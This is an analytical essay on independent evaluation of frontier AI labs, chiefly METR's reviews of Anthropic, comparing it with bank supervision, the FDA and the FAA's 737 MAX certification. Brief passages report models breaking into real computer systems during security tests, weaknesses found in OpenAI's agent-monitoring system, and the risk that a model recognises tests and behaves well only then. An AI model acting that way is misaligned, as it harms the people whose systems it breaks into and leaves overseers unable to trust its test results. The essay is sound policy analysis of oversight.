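In March, METR (2026) asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about its report on Opus 4.6. Two months later it was much less satisfied with the February report's section on automated research, which relied on a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much information about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because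 its own tests suggested that the model could not do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research. An official who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have learned of these objections or of METR's reasons for accepting the rating.

The review of 20 October was more critical still. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A "low" rating based on limited capabilities will become outdated as the models improve, though good safeguards might then keep the risk low.

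They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Redaction can therefore make a company look better as well as protect its secrets.

Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR made only minor changes to wording and method after hearing Anthropic's comments. That counts in the company's favour, although a veto would have been awkward, because people would have asked what had happened to such a well-known reviewer's verdict.

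### A public verdict on private evidence

METR had far more access for its study of Anthropic's research speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They studied data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

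Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) left out much of this uncertainty in its opening line, which reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would have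 thought the company was further from doubling its research speed than its staff did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public still could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded METR, because Anthropic had redacted it. The company said the redactions protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

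Anthropic's reason is serious. METR was investigating whether AI research is speeding up dangerously, and publishing ways to speed it up further would make the problem worse. But almost any good evidence about the speed of research might help a competitor, so the same reason could justify withholding nearly everything. Anthropic, which benefits commercially from secrecy, also decided how to apply that reason.

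METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Without such disclosures, readers may not know to be cautious and may take a report with gaps for the whole story.

In October 2025 METR had gone further by giving a public opinion on Anthropic's redactions to its own risk report. METR assessed whether Anthropic had described the scope of the redactions honestly, whether its reasons were sound and fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether the redactions affected any disagreement between the two organisations. It found the redactions small and justified on balance. In November the redactions covered METR's own evidence, which made METR less suitable to judge them. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the company's board and,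 in some cases, to regulators. Officials who had read the full and redacted versions could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR did in 2025.

### Is it too early for audits?

Some people in the field doubt that confidential audits are the right goal. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing AI companies. Financial auditors check accounts that follow agreed rules, but AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra argues that researchers cannot work out what the standards should be if they have to rely on the private judgement of a few evaluators.

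Her argument applies best to questions on which experts disagree. If twenty independent researchers could see the evidence behind Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment, some would probably notice weaknesses that three METR staff had missed. It applies less well to questions that one inspector with access can settle, such as whether a filter was switched on. Publishing also can't help when the evidence itself is dangerous, such as a model's detailed answers about pathogens. Evaluators could publish their evidence by default and keep secret only what would help attackers or competitors, but someone would again have to decide what that includes.

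### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting *embedded evaluators*, who would work inside it on a continuing basis with access like an employee's. They would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and report incidents. They could examine both how it trains its models and the finished product.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give this access to a METR team of six, who use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that they could publish their conclusions without a veto, an improvement on the terms METR had agreed earlier for the review of 20 October. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal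 AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. The update lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it for money or operations.

The agreement with Accenture, which Anthropic had announced on 18 September, is hard to reconcile with that standard. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture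 while saying that pooled or government money would be better. The two companies also have a commercial partnership, announced in December 2025, under which Accenture helps businesses adopt Claude.

Accenture's evaluators would be in a stronger position if their pay and promotion did not depend on managers who want to keep Anthropic as a client and partner. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees can hardly matter to its survival, but Arthur Andersen hardly needed Enron's fees to survive either, and the staff whose careers depended on the Enron account still gave in to the client.

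Embedded evaluators can look, ask questions and publish, but they cannot stop a training run or a model release. If METR's team found something alarming, it could warn Anthropic's managers and then the public, perhaps without some of the details. Anthropic would still decide what to do, and it says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose errors in a company's own work. In the summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to analyse, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. They searched it and found a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts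 and found nothing else as serious.

Evaluators need competence as well as access. Even an evaluator with a desk and a staff pass may not know which of several thousand experiments to examine. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, an AI company that is also discussing evaluation with Anthropic, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### What other developers allow

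METR has run pilot risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have given it access and free use of their models. xAI is not on its list of past partners. No other developer on the list is known to have matched the access that Anthropic gave METR in October.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could redact confidential information from the public report but had no right to approve it. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

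Any of the four companies could also have left the exercise without METR announcing it. If eight companies had joined and the four with the most worrying results had left, readers would have seen the same four names and concluded that the industry was in better shape than it was. Nothing indicates that this happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out because companies had the right to leave silently. That right may have been needed to get cautious companies to take part in a pilot.

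OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of its GPT-5 model before METR published it in August 2025. METR removed details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an earlier report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the cuts did not affect the conclusions or the tone. He thought such a review was reasonable for a document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". People who cite METR's evaluations as proof of oversight may be claiming more than METR does.

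OpenAI has since let outsiders test the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported on 22 October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit group, had spent three weeks on this and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic for three weeks in March. Visits like these can uncover particular faults, but an evaluator who leaves after three weeks will not see whether the company fixes them.

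Developers have some reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access to secrets, because each person with access is another person the secrets could be stolen from. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds confidential material from several rival developers is an attractive target, so evaluators with deep access will need security nearly as good as the developers' own.

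### Is METR independent enough?

A month before METR's staff moved in, Gyges (2026) flatly answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges first objects to METR's personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standards of independence for accountants.

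METR's finances also connect it indirectly to Anthropic. It refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. It received $10 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

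These ties do not show that anyone has influenced METR's findings. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so the RAND money is at most about a seventh of that sum. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic more than once, most sharply five weeks after Gyges wrote. But an outsider cannot tell whether an evaluator without friends at the company would have been harsher. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. METR could adopt such rules on its own, though they would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

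Other critics distrust evaluators for nearly the opposite reason. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many believe that AI could destroy humanity. Affection for Anthropic would tempt METR to understate the risk and alarm about AI would tempt it to overstate it, but these biases may not cancel out. If a group with neither connection reached similar conclusions from the same evidence, that would reassure both sets of critics, which is a good argument for Anthropic's decision to use several evaluators.

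Outside evaluators are also limited by their small staffs. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The study of research speed took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Auditors never check everything, though, and a small team that chooses its own samples can still catch a common fault. If 5 per cent of a company's safety records contained a certain error, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But a small team will probably miss a fault that occurs only in one unusual part of the company, which it may not know exists.

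The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes. Gyges gives this objection the least weight, but it may be the hardest to answer. Evaluators who depend on an invitation have a reason to be tactful, as the government testing institutes do. METR has some protection, because its departure would be public and a company that expelled its evaluators after a critical report would embarrass itself badly. Anthropic could more easily refuse particular requests, as it was entitled to do in the study of research speed, and outsiders would probably not notice. Evaluators could counter this by publishing how many requests a company refused and what kinds of information they asked for. A contract could also require several months' notice before either side ended the arrangement, and guarantee the evaluators a final report.

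### What happened to the supervisors inside banks

Amodei cited banking as a precedent because American bank supervisors have long worked on the premises of the largest banks. These supervisors have legal powers over banks that METR doesn't have over Anthropic. A bank can't refuse to show them its records or ask them to leave, and the agencies that employ them can order it to change its practices. But the law treats supervisors' findings as confidential, while METR can publish its conclusions.

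After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the biggest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what its own supervisors had done wrong. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, many of them New York Fed staff. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and so were less forceful in finding problems and following up on them. Staff were afraid to speak up and waited to learn what their superiors thought. One person told him they had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. The New York Fed kept the report confidential until the official inquiry into the crisis released it in 2011.

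Beim advised the New York Fed to hire people who would think critically and challenge their colleagues. One of the experts it later hired was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in the autumn of 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months.

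Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. In one, supervisors discuss a deal in which Goldman would temporarily hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which would help Santander look stronger to its regulators. The head of the team had called the deal legal but shady. After a cautious meeting with Goldman, one supervisor suggested assuring the bank that the team's questions were not necessarily a criticism, so as not to discourage it from disclosing such deals in future.

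These supervisors had a legal right to the information, but they still worried that they would get less of it if they asked a blunt question. METR's staff have much more reason to worry, because Anthropic voluntarily supplies everything they see.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations and said it had fired Segarra because of her performance. She sued, and the courts dismissed her case without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. Journalists chose the excerpts, and a few uncomfortable conversations in 46 hours of recordings do not prove that the supervision failed. But the conversations fit what Beim had heard from others two years before Segarra arrived.

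More supervisors would not necessarily have helped. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase had around a hundred of them on site, and traders in its London chief investment office still lost about $6 billion. The supervisors had paid that office little attention. A hundred outside evaluators would be an enormous team at Anthropic, and they could still look in the wrong place.

The New York Fed's troubles were partly internal, because supervisors who disagreed with their superiors had no way to say so outside the Fed. Evaluators can avoid this more easily because they are free to publish dissent. METR disclosed in November that its team had not agreed unanimously on how fast Anthropic was moving, whereas the public learned of Segarra's disagreement only because she had secretly recorded it. Evaluators could also have one group of staff negotiate access and another write the findings, so that the people who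 must stay on good terms with the company don't also judge it.

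## Why did people come to believe drug and aircraft regulators, and when were they wrong to?

Anthropic's internal evaluators can criticise a model but cannot keep it off the market. Two American agencies have that power over other industries. A company cannot sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. Patients and passengers trust these decisions without reading the test reports. The FDA won much of this trust after two drug disasters, while the FAA lost some of it when two new airliners crashed within five months.

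### A poison that was legal to sell

Until 1938 an American company could legally sell a drug without testing whether it was safe. In 1937 the chief chemist of the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that people had taken safely as tablets. He dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

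The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search for the remaining bottles, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it had none. That allowed the FDA to charge Massengill with misbranding. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no case. The company's owner said he felt no responsibility, and the company paid a fine of about $26,000.

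According to the FDA's own history, a stronger drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years when the deaths led Congress to pass it in June 1938. Companies now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the episode, describes how this turned an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

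### Frances Kelsey and the sixty days

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined. Her supervisors thought it would be "a very easy one", she recalled in her autobiography (quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026).

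Kelsey found the evidence of safety too weak and asked for more. Each time she judged the application incomplete, the 60 days started again. Merrell pressed her constantly, and she kept refusing. About a year later, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which were eventually found in thousands of babies. In the United States, Merrell had already given thalidomide to about 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency tied 17 births with such defects to the drug.

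In October 1962, Congress unanimously passed a law under which companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies by qualified experts. They also needed the FDA's explicit approval, so they could not sell a drug before the agency had finished its review. John Swann, an FDA historian quoted in the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, says people began to expect the government to protect them.

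Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and some critics think the FDA's fame owes too much to the story. A 2024 Cato Institute article cites two drug researchers who believe thalidomide would have passed even the 1962 rules, because the strain of rodent that could have revealed the danger was not in common use. They may be right about the tests, but the FDA had more than a year to approve the drug under the weaker rules of 1960 and did not, contrary to the article's inference that it would certainly have done so. Kelsey's refusal delayed the drug until evidence arrived from countries that had approved it sooner, so a regulator can benefit from this kind of delay only if the drug is already in use elsewhere.

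### Why the power to refuse makes a company's claims believable

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, argues that the agency's power has come mainly from its reputation. The FDA can refuse a drug before anyone sells it, whereas most agencies can act only after a product is on sale, by fining its maker or seizing stock. This power to refuse drugs gives the FDA more influence over research, advertising and medical practice than its modest resources would otherwise allow.

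Suppose a company suspects that its drug does not work. Proper trials would cost $50 million, the drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing them by luck, and approval would be worth $500 million. The expected payoff is $25 million, less than the cost of the trials, so the company gives up. A company whose drug works might have an 80 per cent chance of passing, for an expected payoff of $400 million, so it goes ahead. Without the FDA, both companies would sell their drugs, and a doctor could not easily tell which one worked. Much of the agency's effect therefore comes from deterring companies from applying for approval of drugs they doubt.

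Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, built a mathematical model of approval regulation in which a company submits a product, an experiment tests it, and the regulator approves or rejects it. In the model, approval raises consumers' confidence because the worst products never reach them and they know more about those that do. The model assumes that the experiments are observable, unbiased and impossible to predict.

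A regulator also has to want to refuse bad products. Carpenter describes the FDA's reputation as one that inspires "praise and fear". Patients see the agency as a protector, and companies fear it because it can keep them out of the world's most profitable drug market. The FDA would lose standing with doctors, Congress and the public if it approved a deadly drug, so it has a strong reason to examine the evidence closely.

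Drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992, and their fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost. This does little harm because the agency cannot lose a client by rejecting a drug. A website owner who disliked TRUSTe's inspection could buy another company's seal, but a drug company cannot seek US approval from another agency.

A concern for reputation does not always lead to good decisions. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described Carpenter's history as a story of regulators who entrenched and extended their power. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, called much of the book superb history but said the book was less useful for explaining what motivates regulators. Reputation can explain almost any decision afterwards, since an agency might refuse a drug to look careful or approve it to look helpful.

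### The drugs that patients did not get

Officials who fear blame tend to approve drugs too slowly. An official who approves a harmful drug may face grieving parents and a congressional hearing, but one who delays a useful drug is rarely blamed for the deaths during the delay, because nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved.

The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 afterwards. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. Some of the missing drugs presumably did not work. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that the FDA acts as a referee for medical research, and that without one, cheap and poor trials would drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell the difference.

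In the 1980s, people with AIDS knew they were dying while they waited for drugs to be approved. Protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and the agency created faster routes to approval for drugs against fatal diseases. A 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees also set deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data.

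The FDA has made mistakes in the other direction too. In 1995 it approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, with a label stating that slow absorption was believed to make the drug less attractive to abusers. No clinical trial had shown this, but Purdue's sales staff used the claim to persuade doctors. The FDA official who oversaw the review later took a job at Purdue. Doctors had good reason to believe the FDA about whether OxyContin relieved pain, since trials had measured that, but they were wrong to give the same trust to the untested claim about abuse.

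### How Boeing's engineers came to certify the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every airliner, so for decades it authorised some of the manufacturers' own engineers to approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to choose each of these engineers, and they reported to its specialists. From 2009 Boeing worked under a newer scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, in which the company chose the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers. About 45 people at the FAA oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing staff in the scheme.

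Passengers had little reason to notice, because accidents on major American airlines killed only one passenger between February 2009 and October 2018. Foreign regulators usually accepted an FAA certificate after only limited checks of their own.

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In each case a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

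Boeing added the MCAS software because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in steep climbs. In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the tail surface about four times as far and act at low speeds. In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general and the House transportation committee both found that important facts had not reached the people who needed them.

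| What Boeing knew before the first crash | Who did not know |
|---|---|
| The 2016 redesign made MCAS much more powerful | Key FAA certification engineers, and the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed |
| A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic | The FAA |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | The FAA and the airlines |
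| MCAS existed | Most of the pilots, because Boeing had obtained the FAA's agreement to leave it out of their manual |

The FAA's flight-test staff had seen the MCAS redesign, but no one at the agency understood its full significance. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play MCAS down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

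The House committee found that some of the Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about problems and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These engineers in effect worked for both Boeing and the FAA, but only Boeing decided their promotions.

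In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

### Trust that outlived the system that earned it

The FAA's certificate looked the same after 2009 as before, so people went on trusting it. They could not have quickly detected a weaker system from its safety record either. Suppose one in 50 designs approved under the older system was dangerous, and one in ten under the newer one. If manufacturers produced five new designs in a decade, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that the newer system approved no dangerous design in those ten years.

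After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and most other countries followed before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. European regulators had kept engineers who could assess the aircraft independently, and they did so before letting it return to service two months after the Americans. Countries without such expertise had to choose which foreign regulator to believe.

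### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The American economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them, for example by keeping out new competitors. Capture can also come from habit, because officials who spend their days with a company's staff may begin to see problems as the company does. Beim found this among bank supervisors in New York.

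There was evidence of capture at the FAA, where managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request, according to the House committee. But elected politicians also wanted the FAA to delegate more work. Three weeks before the first crash, President Trump signed a bipartisan law that encouraged further delegation. Even independent officials would have missed the danger, because the FAA did not know what MCAS could do.

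*Regulating by Repute*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, presents Carpenter's history as an answer to theories that predict industry will capture regulators everywhere. An agency that values its reputation risks damaging it by giving in to industry. The FAA valued its reputation too, so concern for reputation cannot be the whole explanation. Four conditions help distinguish the FDA's treatment of new drugs from the FAA's treatment of the MAX.

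| Condition | FDA and new drugs since 1962 | FAA and the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | A drug stays off the market until the agency says yes | The same power in law, but key engineers did not know there was anything to refuse |
| Its own expertise | Staff doctors and statisticians reanalyse the results of trials | Few specialists, whom managers sometimes overruled |
| Independent data | Companies run the trials, but under FDA rules, and inspectors check the places where they take place | Boeing's own assessments, many of them approved by Boeing staff |
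| Exposure to blame | The agency makes a public decision on each drug | Severe after a crash, but weaker earlier, when Boeing's staff approved much of the detail |

The OxyContin label fits the same pattern, because the FDA had no trial data on abuse and relied on a plausible argument. In December 2020, Congress tried to fix the FAA's oversight of manufacturers. The agency must now approve the people inside manufacturers who act on its behalf, companies may not pressure them, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about software such as MCAS.

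### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026 Amodei argued that frontier AI models, like cars, aeroplanes or drugs, should have to pass rigorous tests, and that governments should block or reverse the release of those that fail (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

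1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and could also stop training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access much like an employee's at every frontier developer.
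4. A significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before its developer could use it to help build later models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The law would moderate how quickly AI's capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to stop training goes further than the EU's power to withdraw a model already on sale, and much further than the current British and American tests. The FDA's power over drug trials is a precedent. A company must notify the agency before giving an experimental drug to people, and the agency can halt the trial. The case for early control is stronger in AI because an untested drug harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse, but Anthropic's models broke into other companies' computers during tests.

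The fourth principle resembles the law under which Kelsey worked. A waiting period that ends on a set date unless officials act favours the company whenever the agency is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this fault in a separate proposal for compulsory government tests. Testers could not block a model, and a developer could release it once a deadline had passed, so the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to finish on time. Amodei's version is better in that the agency could extend the period.

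Anthropic's earlier proposals to lawmakers were narrower. A confidential draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). No one could have met that test for thalidomide in 1960. Merrell had to prove that the drug was safe, so Kelsey could withhold approval without proving that it would cause harm.

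*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) also lists an option that would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Officials could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or act on a finding of serious risk by the company or the evaluator. But if a qualified evaluator with enough time and access found the risk acceptable, the agency could not overrule it. That would remove much of what made the FDA believable. Amodei's November text is broader and would let the government block any model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public" through a well-defined process, but the burden of proof would still be on officials rather than the developer.

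The draft bill would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Boeing's engineers' salaries did not formally depend on their findings either. The June framework has better ideas, including shared funding, limits on staff moving between evaluators and developers, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators, much as in Gujarat.

### Is the proposal regulatory capture?

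David Sacks argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb, and that they would not work "for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also objected to a training threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what he said leading models need, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In September he had said that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

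Critics with different politics share part of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about a commercial race but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares. A rule that slowed every company down could help the one that was ahead.

Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. In medicine, a small company can rarely afford the trials for a new drug alone. The 1962 law therefore gave large drug companies some protection from competition, while also protecting patients from untested drugs. A rule can benefit both established companies and the public, so showing that a company would benefit is not enough to show that the rule is bad.

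Anthropic's June framework would exempt most small firms. It covers only developers that exceed the 10²⁵ threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below both financial limits would be exempt, however large its model. This answers much of Sacks's objection, but the framework would often not cover smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which VandeHei and Allen note have long worried safety advocates.

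Amodei's position on other laws also counts against the charge. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably ask for a single weak federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and as not wanting compliance to protect companies from liability. Yet the October draft would have overridden some state laws, so lawmakers should judge Anthropic by the text its lobbyists bring them.

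He replies to those who prefer voluntary action that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, even if all the others behave safely (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Liability does not address this problem well, because it applies after the harm is done, and the harm may cost more than everything the company owns.

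In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that the proposal is too weak. His group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He also doubts that a clear procedure could prevent disputes over whether to block a model, because risk assessment is so immature. But he supports the power to block models because he thinks companies cannot be left to weigh the public's risks against their own gains.

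Congress may not pass such a law soon in any case. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

### What an AI regulator would lack

The FDA approves a fixed product. A tablet approved in 1990 contains the same molecule today, and thirty years of use have added to the evidence about it. An AI developer can change a model within weeks, customers can connect it to tools that its testers never tried, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. An approval for an AI model would need to specify which changes required a new review, or it would soon cover a system nobody had examined.

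Drug reviewers also have an agreed test. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, and everyone knows beforehand which outcome counts, such as survival after five years. No such test exists for whether a model would evade human control, which is why Cotra thinks audits are premature. A trial with several thousand patients can also reveal a side effect that affects one in a hundred, but researchers can't measure how often a model causes catastrophes by letting them happen.

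AI tests poorly satisfy the three assumptions in the model by Carpenter and colleagues. Outsiders could not observe most of METR's evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research. Test results may also be biased because an AI model, unlike a drug, can recognise a test and behave well during it. A developer that knows the official tests can also predict the results, since it can run the tests in private and train the model until it passes. A regulator could make the results less predictable by keeping its tests secret and changing them often, but this would make its decisions harder for outsiders to check.

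A regulator's reputation also depends on how many decisions it makes. The FDA approves about fifty new drugs in a typical year, so doctors have had many chances to learn how often it is wrong. Only about five companies build frontier models. Each refusal by an AI regulator would be a national political event, and a president who wanted American companies to stay ahead of China could pressure the agency. But as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, a government could test so few developers itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

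*Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval rules for frontier AI but lists steps that governments should take before applying them. Governments may wait a long time for an agreed test of safety, but they could already follow Kelsey's simpler rule of refusing approval when the evidence is inadequate. She refused thalidomide on those grounds, without knowing what harm the drug did. Jurkovic and colleagues similarly found the evidence in Anthropic's August report inadequate, although they thought the risk was probably low.

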